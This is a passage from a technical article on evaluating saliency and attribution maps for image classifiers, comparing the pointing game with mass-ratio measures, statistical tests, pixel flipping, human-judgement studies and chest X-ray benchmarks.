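Taking absolute values can change the result only for maps whose lowest value is negative and at least as far from zero as their highest value, so an evaluator can easily count these maps to find the largest possible effect. If there are 10 among 565 maps, the overall score can change by at most 10/565, or 1.8 percentage points. If half of the maps are affected in this way, the evaluator needs to report both scores or justify choosing one.

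## What one hit or miss per image leaves out

Even with fixed rules for ties and signs, the pointing game reduces each map to a hit or a miss. A map concentrated on the object and a map that covers the whole picture can both score a hit. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) proposes a graded score that uses every value in the map.

### The Weighting Game

The score is a mass ratio, the share of a map's total attribution that lies inside the object mask:

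mass ratio = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, and dᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. In the 20-pixel map used earlier to illustrate hits and misses, the values sum to 36, of which 20 lies on the object, so the mass ratio is 0.56. Changing the top right pixel from 0 to 9 turns the hit into a miss, but the mass ratio only falls to 20/45 = 0.44.

Raatikainen and Rahtu first enlarge the mask, because the edges of an object may also matter to the classifier. They count a pixel as inside if a 9 × 9 square centred on it touches the object, which adds 4 pixels on each side. The mask of a square object 30 pixels wide grows from 900 to 1,444 pixels, compared with 3,600 under the pointing game's usual 15-pixel tolerance.

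Two pairs of maps show how the games differ. A map for "zebra" and a map for "person" both score a hit, but 61.6% of the zebra map's mass lies on the zebra and only 14.7% of the person map's mass lies on the person. Maps for "horse" and "boat" both score a miss because their peaks fall just outside the outlines, although 64.6% of the horse map's mass lies on the horse and 52.6% of the boat map's mass lies on the boat. A 15-pixel tolerance might have turned these two misses into hits, but the zebra and person maps would still have scored the same.

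The researchers then scored six attribution methods on four networks, using COCO validation images. Five of the methods belong to the CAM family. The sixth, guided backpropagation, blocks negative gradients during the backward pass. The table gives the mass ratio before the slash and the pointing-game score after it, both as percentages.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16-BN | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
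| Grad-CAM | 30.5 / 38.0 | 29.2 / 36.6 | 26.7 / 32.4 | 14.6 / 15.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 / 38.0 | 29.0 / 36.4 | 16.2 / 14.6 | 16.1 / 14.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 24.5 / 25.9 | 21.7 / 23.6 | 16.5 / 16.3 | 16.7 / 17.2 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 / 29.3 | 19.3 / 23.2 | 23.7 / 26.3 | 22.2 / 30.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 / 29.8 | 22.0 / 33.7 | 27.7 / 32.2 | 13.2 / 13.7 |
| LayerCAM | 20.3 / 28.8 | 22.3 / 34.5 | 30.6 / 34.2 | 22.5 / 30.5 |

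On ResNet50, guided backpropagation ranks third by mass and last by pointing. It leads Ablation-CAM by 3.4 points on mass and trails it by 3.4 on pointing. Only 7 of the table's 60 pairs of methods (15 per network) change order between the two measures. Three of those involve guided backpropagation on ResNet50, and in the other four the methods are within 1.5 points of each other on both measures. On VGG16-BN, both measures rank all six methods in the same order.

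Comparisons between networks change more. The best pointing score is 38.0% on ResNet50 and 34.2% on ViT-B/32, but the best mass ratios are almost equal, at 30.5% and 30.6%. For objects that cover less than 10% of the picture, ViT-B/32 leads by 13.8% to 11.9%. Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that the pointing game may overlook the low resolution of maps from the late layers of convolutional networks. Low resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because the CAM maps from both networks start as 7 × 7 grids. In the paper's example pictures, the ResNet50 maps also spread more widely over the grid.

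### The sampling error of a hit rate

A score based on hits and misses is also less precise than it may look. If the pictures are a random sample and a method scores a hit on a share p of n pictures, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Playing the network backward*, AttnLRP scored 0.855 on 565 photographs. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is ±2.9 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 4,800 photographs.

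Among scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean p, hits and misses have the largest possible variance. For any such score x, x² is at most x, so the variance, which is the mean of x² minus p², is at most p(1 − p), and it equals that only if every score is 0 or 1. Suppose a mass ratio averages 0.5 over 565 images, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its 95% interval is ±1.6 percentage points, while a hit rate of 0.5 has an interval of ±4.1 points. The hit rate would need about six times as many images for the same precision.

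The extra precision helps only if the gaps between methods shrink less than the error. On ResNet50, the gap between the best and worst methods in the Weighting Game paper was 12.1 points by pointing and 10.2 by mass, so a proportionally larger drop in the standard error would have made those methods easier to tell apart.

The formula applies to an average over pictures. In an average over classes, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, a small class can add a lot of noise. Suppose 20 classes count equally and one has only 10 pictures, half of them hits. The standard error for that class is 15.8 points, and this alone gives the overall score a standard error of 0.8 points.

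### Comparing two methods on the same pictures

Confidence intervals for separate scores are a poor way to compare two methods, because both methods usually score a hit on the easy pictures and a miss on the hard ones. McNemar's test uses only the pictures on which they disagree. Let b be the number of pictures where only the first method scores a hit, and c the number where only the second does. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

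(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

LRP-γ scored 0.873 on the same 565 photographs, or 493 hits compared with 483 for AttnLRP. The published scores do not show how many photographs one method hit and the other missed, so the next table uses two possible counts.

| | Both hit | Only LRP-γ hits | Only AttnLRP hits | Both miss | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
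| Few disagreements | 478 | 15 | 5 | 67 | 5.0 |
| Many disagreements | 458 | 35 | 25 | 47 | 1.7 |

The scores differ by 1.8 points in both rows, but the difference is significant only in the first. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than the 3.84 cut-off. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time, so the result is still significant at the 5% level. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 565 photographs, a difference of 1.8 points would have been well within the ±4.0 margin of error.

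Readers can run this test only if the researchers publish the result for every picture. Readers also need to allow for the number of comparisons. The 16 rows for this network form 120 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about six pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Nishankar and colleagues use Friedman tests, which compare several methods by their ranks on each picture, and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For hits and misses, the Friedman test is equivalent to Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test to more than two methods.

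### Counting more than one point

Researchers began to replace the single point well before the Weighting Game. Gu and colleagues' 2018 version requires all of a map's strongest pixels to lie inside the box, and they ran it at a range of thresholds. Their contrastive version of LRP consistently beat ordinary LRP, but guided backpropagation did better on VGG16 when only the strongest pixels remained.

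Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write that Gu and colleagues found the original game "too forgiving". Gu and colleagues made a narrower objection, about the high score of the centre baseline. A map that peaks at the centre for no good reason scores just as well. Requiring more of its pixels to lie in the box makes a lucky hit less likely.

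Iwana and colleagues used a thresholded game to test SGLRP, a variant of LRP that subtracts evidence for other classes in proportion to their probabilities. Their formula counts each pixel above the threshold as a separate hit or miss, so each picture gets a graded score. They define the "energy" that sets the threshold as a share of the positive pixels, whereas Gu and colleagues use a share of the total value. For example, if one pixel has a value of 90 and 99 other positive pixels add up to 10, keeping 67% of the total value leaves one pixel, but keeping 67% of the positive pixels leaves 67.

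On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, scored higher than SGLRP below an energy threshold of 67%, and SGLRP scored higher at or above it.

One result does not fit the published formula. Random maps scored almost zero at every level, but the share of randomly chosen pixels that fall inside a box should be about the same as the share of the picture the box covers, which averaged 59% in Nishankar and colleagues' ImageNet-S sample. Random maps should score near zero if every remaining pixel had to lie inside the box, so the experiment may have used Gu and colleagues' stricter rule.

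### The energy-based pointing game

*Score-CAM* (2019) dropped the threshold and introduced the mass ratio as the "energy-based pointing game", with a bounding box as the mask. Score-CAM is a CAM method that weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when the network is given only the parts of the picture that the map highlights. The test used 500 ImageNet pictures, each with one box and an object that filled no more than half the area. Score-CAM's mass ratio was 63.7%, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 41.3% for plain gradients.

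Later papers found a much smaller lead over Grad-CAM. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) and *IS-CAM* (2020) both introduce new CAM methods and report results for the same two earlier methods.

| Source | ImageNet pictures | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score-CAM* | 500 | 48.1% | 63.7% | 15.6 points |
| *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* | 1,000 | 47.8% | 51.1% | 3.4 points |
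| *IS-CAM*, VGG-16 | 2,000 | 42.7% | 43.1% | 0.4 points |

The samples differ, and only the first is known to exclude large objects, but that alone seems unlikely to have shrunk the lead from 15.6 points to 0.4. In the *IS-CAM* comparison, all six methods are within 0.8 points of one another on each of three networks, so its rankings are weak evidence of which method is better.

The review *Explaining What Machines See* reports that recent studies frequently use the energy-based game. This version can separate methods with similar scores in the ordinary game. *G-CAME* (2023) compares its explanations of object detectors with those of an older method, D-RISE. The peak lay in the right box for 98% of the G-CAME maps and 86% of the D-RISE maps, but the mass ratios used in the energy-based game were more than 65% for G-CAME and 18.4% for D-RISE.

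Nishankar and colleagues also found large drops in their 2026 benchmark. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but its mass ratios on these networks were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. On MobileViT-v2, it beat VarGrad, a method based on the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, by 1.00 to 0.90 in the pointing game, but both methods had a mass ratio of 0.55.

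These drops have two causes that the benchmark does not separate, the change of metric and the change of mask. It used bounding boxes for the pointing game and exact outlines for the mass ratio. This change of mask alone lowers the expected score of an uninformative map from 0.59 to 0.18. Scoring the peaks against the outlines as well would have shown how much of each drop came from the mask.

### Biases of the mass ratio

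A uniform map's mass ratio equals the share of the picture inside the mask, so high scores are easy to get when the object is large. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measured this effect on ImageNet and VOC07, using bounding boxes and counting only positive values. A uniform map scored 0.547 on ImageNet and 0.322 on VOC07, where a picture often contains several classes. The CAM scores of 42% to 52% in the two later papers above are therefore hard to judge without a uniform map's score on the same pictures.

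To correct for box size, Kohlbrenner and colleagues divided each mass ratio by the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform map scores 1. On ImageNet, this correction reversed the ranking of guided backpropagation and a composite form of LRP, which applies different propagation rules in different layers.

| Measure on ImageNet | Uniform map | Guided backpropagation | Composite LRP, α = 1 |
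|---|---|---|---|
| Mass ratio, all pictures | 0.547 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Mass ratio, boxes up to a quarter of the picture | 0.128 | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| Size-weighted ratio, all pictures | 1.000 | 1.640 | 1.704 |

The correction introduces a bias toward small objects. A map with all its mass inside a box that covers half the picture gets a weighted score of only 2, while a map with just 10% of its mass inside a box that covers 1% of the picture scores 10. A few tiny objects can therefore dominate the average. Reporting the plain ratio for several ranges of object size, next to the score of a uniform map, avoids this problem.

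Diffuse maps have the opposite problem from maps of large objects, because a faint background can make the mass ratio low. Suppose 1,000 pixels on the object have a value of 1 and the other 49,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 map have a value of 0.05. This background would be barely visible in a heatmap, but it adds up to 2,459, so the mass ratio is only 0.29, even though the map scores a hit in the pointing game. Subtracting the lowest value from every pixel, as min-max scaling does, removes the background and raises the mass ratio to 1 without moving the peak.

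This may partly explain D-RISE's low mass ratio. D-RISE adapts RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the classifier's score for the masked picture. Nearly every pixel gets a positive value, because the classifier usually gives some score even when a mask hides the object. RISE also had the lowest mass ratio of the eight methods in the *Score-CAM* test, at 36.3%. Whether this positive background should count against a method depends on what its values mean. In LRP, each value is a share of the output score, so the total has a clear interpretation. In a RISE map, a constant added to every pixel gives no reason to prefer one location over another.

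Evaluators have treated the values and the mask differently, but have often given the resulting measures the same name. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls the mass ratio "relevance mass accuracy" and uses it on computer-generated scenes where the exact outline of every object is known.

| Source | Mask | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Raatikainen and Rahtu | Outline plus 4 pixels | Values of the map |
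| *Score-CAM* | Box | Values of the map |
| *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* | Box | After min-max scaling |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Box | Positive values only |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Outline | Absolute values, then min-max scaling |
| *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* | Outline | Colour channels combined into non-negative values |

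The formula needs a rule for negative values. If a map has a total of 5 on the object and −4 elsewhere, the unmodified formula gives 5/1 = 5, but a share cannot exceed 1. A map of zeros gives 0/0, so the program also needs a rule for blank maps. The CLEVR-XAI study tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and reported the best one for each method and metric, so a poor choice of combination did not count against any method.

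Coarse maps also spread mass past the edges of small objects. Suppose a 7 × 7 grid has one nonzero cell, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels. The result is a smooth peak 64 pixels wide at its base. Even if a square object 30 pixels wide is centered under the peak, only 52% of the map's mass falls on it. Extending the object's region by 4 pixels on each side, as in the Weighting Game, raises this to 70%. The pointing game again scores a hit, which seems right because the peak is centered on the object.

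### What the single point does well

Zhang and colleagues saw an advantage in the single point because it does not require a map to cover the whole object. The mass ratio does not require this either, since a map whose only nonzero pixel is on the object has a mass ratio of 1. The mass ratio also needs no threshold.

The peak has an advantage over the mass ratio when the methods being compared use unrelated scales, because the peak depends only on which pixel has the highest value. Squaring every value of a non-negative map, or adding the same number to each, leaves the peak in place but can change the mass ratio considerably.

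CLEVR-XAI's second measure, relevance rank accuracy, also depends only on the order of the values. If the object covers K pixels, the score is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object. This rewards covering the whole object, so a method that marks only a dog's head and ranks the background above the rest of the dog loses points. Ties can affect this score too. In the 20-pixel example, the object covers four pixels. The three highest values, 8, 5 and 4, are all on it, but a 3 on the object and a 3 on the background tie for fourth place. The score is 1 or 0.75, depending on which the program takes.

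An evaluator can report both whether the map's peak hits the object and the mass ratio, which is the share of the map's mass on the object. The person map in the Weighting Game paper would then be a hit with 14.7% of its mass on the person.

### Other tests with the same name

A published pointing-game score may come from a different kind of test. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) used a grid version that they credit to Böhle and colleagues. They joined pictures into 25 grids of 2 × 2 and computed a map for each class in a grid. A map counted as a hit if most of its 15,000 highest values fell in the quadrant with that class's picture. Integrated gradients scored 0.66, and their own method, which repeats integrated gradients while keeping the top features already found, scored 0.83.

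The grid version needs no outlines or boxes, because the evaluator knows where each picture is. It also accepts a peak on the background of the right picture, which the ordinary game counts as a miss. Its scores can be imprecise. Twenty-five grids yield at most 100 maps, so the 95% interval around a score of 0.66 is at least ±9 points, and maps from the same grid are not independent.

InterpretDL's PointGame class reports precision, recall and an F1 score that combines the two. On the 20-pixel example, its default threshold keeps the five values above 2. Four of them lie on the object, so precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. The same map has a mass ratio of 0.56 and counts as a hit in the original game.

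*Abs-CAM* (2022) uses the original formula, hits divided by hits plus misses, but defines hits as the "number of points" inside the box. It reports 0.652 for its own method and 0.589 for Grad-CAM on 300 pictures. If each picture gave one hit or miss, a plain average would be a multiple of 1/300, and the closest to 0.652 are 0.650 and 0.653. The test therefore probably counted several points per picture, which makes its result closer to InterpretDL's precision than to a pointing-game score.

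## Whether a hit says anything about the model or helps its users

The pointing game and the mass ratio both compare a map with an object mask. Neither measures whether the map helps people who look at it or reflects what the classifier used. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) examined the benefit to people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, by comparing the pointing-game results of individual maps with the decisions people made after seeing those maps.

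### People judging a classifier's labels

The researchers recruited 320 lay people online, 161 for photographs from ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 dog breeds. For each question, participants saw a photograph, the label that the network ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence in that label, then judged whether the label was correct. After five practice questions, everyone answered 40 more. Ten of those 40 had clear answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on them.

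One group saw only the label and the confidence. Two groups also saw an attribution map, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbations, whose summed and blurred masks appeared in the earlier comparison of tie rules. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network trained to mark whatever stands out in a picture, so the heatmap contained no information about ResNet-34. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the picture, as measured by ResNet-34's features.

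For each dataset, the study used 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it misclassified, and 150 adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. Only the "all" columns include the adversarial photographs.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, all | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
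|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 85.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 89.1 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 89.3 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped most, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On the dog photographs, people who saw extremal perturbations did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. They accepted 73% of the network's labels on unaltered photographs, compared with 67% for those who saw no explanation. This made them more accurate at judging correct labels but less accurate at judging incorrect ones.

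The study deliberately included many difficult pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often each kind occurs in practice, accuracy rose to as much as 88.8% with heatmaps, against 84.8% with confidence alone. Most labels are right in practice, so accepting them more readily does less harm to accuracy. On the dog pictures, after the same reweighting, people who saw heatmaps still did worse than the 81.1% scored by a simple program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5.

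One of the paper's examples suggests why a map that marks the object may not help much with this task. The network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Grad-CAM marked the bird, as it might have if the label had been right. The similar photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, which gave people a reason to reject the label.

### The correlation with hits

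Nguyen and colleagues scored the maps with TorchRay, using its default tolerance of 15 pixels and ImageNet's bounding boxes. They included only the 150 correctly classified photographs in each dataset, because the boxes mark the true class and a map for a wrong label explains a different class. The paper's methods section gives 300 per dataset, but its image counts and results section both give 150.

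For each photograph, the researchers compared the map's hit or miss with the accuracy of the people who saw that map. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For Grad-CAM on the dogs and for extremal perturbations on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Two measures of the overlap between map and box correlated no more strongly with accuracy.

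These results do not support the idea that a hit makes a map useful, but the small correlations are weaker evidence against it than they appear. With 150 photographs, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.21 runs from about 0.05 to 0.36. Only about two people saw each map, so the accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and measurements this noisy pull a correlation towards zero.

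A correlation with hits and misses is also small when nearly every map scores a hit. Suppose 135 of the 150 maps score a hit, and two people independently judge each photograph with an average accuracy of 89%. A correlation of 0.21 then means that accuracy is about 15 percentage points higher on hits than on misses. Even a gap that size would not prove that the hits helped, since a clearly visible object makes both a hit and a correct judgement more likely.

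The restriction to correct labels matters more. "Yes" was the right answer for every photograph in the correlation, so any map that persuaded people to accept the label would have looked helpful. The analysis cannot show whether a miss helps people notice that a label is wrong, which may be the most valuable use of a map. The analysis also compares pictures within one method, whereas researchers mostly use the pointing game to choose between methods. Two attribution methods are too few to test whether higher-scoring methods help people more.

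The explanations compared similarly in a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which heatmaps did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. But attribution maps had helped in some tasks with text or medical tables.

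### When the classifier relies on the background

The salient-object heatmap would probably do well in the pointing game, since its purpose is to find the object people notice. It would do equally well for a classifier that ignored the object. A faithful map, however, can score a miss. For the classifier in the first section that recognised wolves by the snow, it peaks on the snow instead of the wolf.

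*Ablation Path Saliency* raises this objection to the pointing game and notes that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses the background. The paper still uses the game, arguing that existing methods' high scores indicate that classifiers rely to a significant degree on the objects themselves. A new method should therefore score at least about as well.

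The reply is reasonable for ordinary photographs. On the difficult subset of the first 1,000 VOC07 pictures, Grad-CAM scored 80.4%, while always pointing at the image centre scored 41.9%. If the network had mostly used the surroundings, a map built from its internal features would be unlikely to find small objects among other classes so often. But this argument is about averages, so it doesn't explain why any particular map missed. It is also weaker for a classifier whose training pictures contain a misleading cue.

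A miss can also come from the explanation method. The paper's method searches for a sequence of masks that gradually remove the picture while keeping its classification, and it smooths the masks to avoid erratic results. In one example, strong smoothing pushed the mask towards a corner of the image. The mask still covered enough of a dog's head to preserve the classification, but its peak lay in front of the nose. One version of the method scored 52.4% on 100 pictures from VOC07. Suppressing values near the image border raised the score to 76.4%.

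The classifier was the same in both runs, so the extra misses without the border correction do not show whether it used the background. The correction may also have helped for an unrelated reason, since objects in photographs are rarely at the edge.

The best version of the method scored 84.3% on the 1,000 pictures, compared with 90.5% for Grad-CAM. *Ablation Path Saliency* suggests that the method might score lower because it is more sensitive to odd behaviour by the classifier, but leaves the question open. The pointing game cannot answer it, because it records the same miss whether the classifier or the method caused it. That would require a test that changes the picture and records how the classifier's output changes.

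### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping is a common test of this kind. A program ranks the pixels by their values in the map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral colour, a batch at a time, and records the class score after each batch. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier relies on most, the score falls quickly.

Suppose the class score falls to 6, 4 and 3 after the first three batches for one map, and to 9, 8 and 4 for another. The area under each curve, divided by its width, gives an average height of 4.25 for the first map and 7.25 for the second. Lower is better, so the first map is more faithful by this measure.

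*Playing the network backward* applied pixel flipping to the same photographs and maps as its pointing game. It replaced pixels with the photograph's average colour, in batches of about 1% of the pixels. The table's last column gives the average class score on ViT-B/16 over the first fifth of the batches. The mass ratio uses exact outlines, and the pointing-game scores use the any-pixel rule.

| Method | Mass ratio | Pointing game | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
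|---|---|---|---|
| RG, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 |
| RG+Eq, tuned for localisation | 0.698 | 0.855 | 7.80 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 |
| RG, reference setting | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 |
| Input gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 |

RG, the study's own routing method, has the highest mass ratio but does clearly worse than AttnLRP on pixel flipping. RG+Eq and AttnLRP have the same pointing-game score, but their pixel-flipping scores differ by 1.37, which is most of the gap between the best method and the plain input gradient. KernelSHAP has the highest pointing-game score but does worse on pixel flipping than SmoothGrad, whose pointing-game score is 25 points lower.

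The two RG rows are especially informative because they use the same method, network and photographs. Tuning RG for localisation raised its mass ratio from 0.509 to 0.711 and its pointing-game score from 0.724 to 0.825, but worsened its pixel-flipping result. A version tuned for faithfulness reached 6.78 on that test, still behind AttnLRP. The localisation setting concentrates the map on a few patches that fit the object's outline. The paper acknowledges that this can remove evidence outside the outline that the network used.

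AttnLRP also leads when pixel flipping stops after the first 5% of the batches, with 7.77 against 8.27 for RG. The measures therefore do not seem to disagree only because pixel flipping uses thousands of pixels and the pointing game uses the peak. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, RG again has the highest mass ratio and versions of LRP do best on pixel flipping.

Pixel flipping is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A photograph with hundreds of pixels replaced by a flat colour is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the class score may fall because of the damage. *Ablation Path Saliency* reports that removing very small parts of a picture sometimes changes the classification far more than their importance would justify. Ties are a problem too, because the order of tied pixels again depends on the sorting program. *Ablation Path Saliency* avoids this by removing all tied pixels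 together.

### Radiologists and the pointing game

People rarely disagree about where the dog is in a photograph, but medical images are harder, so a perfect hit rate on them may be an unrealistic standard. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured how well radiologists themselves do.

Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists, who knew which findings were present, marked the most representative point of each one on the same X-rays. A point inside the first group's outline counted as a hit. For the seven attribution methods, the map's highest pixel was used instead of a radiologist's point. The researchers ran the methods on groups of 30 trained networks and scored only findings that the networks had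 detected, so that classification errors would not lower the maps' scores.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination of method and network. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its hit rate was still on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 43.2%). It was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and significantly higher for none. The maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

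The most puzzling result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks detected them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969, but Grad-CAM scored a hit only 35.7% of the time. Either the networks recognised the devices by something outside the outlines, or Grad-CAM failed to show what they used. Saporta and colleagues point out that a low hit rate can have either cause or both, and that their test cannot separate these cases.

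Maps did fit the outlines better when the network was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.285, and hits gave similar results. The networks may have been most confident when they used the finding itself, but size could also explain part of the relationship, because a large finding is probably easier both to detect and to hit.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, removed much of the uncertainty about the map by changing the network. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch independently, and averages the scores to make its prediction, so the scores show exactly how much each patch contributed. It classified the ten findings almost as well as an ordinary network, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908.

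The next table gives hit rates on the same set of X-rays. The radiologists' figures come from Saporta and colleagues. The Grad-CAM figures are not a repeat of the earlier Grad-CAM result, because they come from EfficientNetV2-S, a different network from the one Saporta and colleagues used.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw patch scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
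| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Average of all ten | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

Even the radiologists scored a hit only about half the time for consolidation, where fluid or other material has replaced air in the lung. A hit rate of 0.5 is therefore close to expert agreement for consolidation but far below it for an enlarged heart.

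MedicalPatchNet's average hit rate of 0.485 is higher than Grad-CAM's, but its peaks still miss more than half the outlines, even though its maps come directly from the scores that make up the prediction. The gap is widest for the enlarged heart. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that radiologists tend to mark the whole heart, while the network responds to the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. If so, the low hit rate there reflects a real difference between the network's evidence and the radiologists' outline.

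Some of the misses may still come from processing. A patch is 64 pixels wide, so its score cannot show which part of the patch mattered. The method can smooth the maps by averaging them over shifted copies of the X-ray, but the averaged map no longer breaks down a single prediction exactly. Wienholt and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies all patch scores by the predicted probability of the finding. This cannot move the peak for a single copy, but the hit rate for support devices fell from 0.668 to 0.409, probably because each shifted copy has its own probability and so gets a different weight in the average.

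Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how the pointing game can score an unfaithful map above a faithful one. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every other X-ray carries the letter L, and a network classifies the X-rays using only the letters. A faithful map always marks the letter, so it never scores a hit. A map that marks bones at random sometimes lands on the fracture and therefore gets a higher score. The example is artificial, but the paper cites earlier research in which networks used such letters to detect pneumonia and COVID-19.

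In one X-ray from the MedicalPatchNet study, both MedicalPatchNet and the ordinary network wrongly reported a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The MedicalPatchNet map and maps from three other methods all pointed to a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The maps exposed a shortcut, but the pointing game could not count this as a hit because the patient had no pneumothorax to outline.
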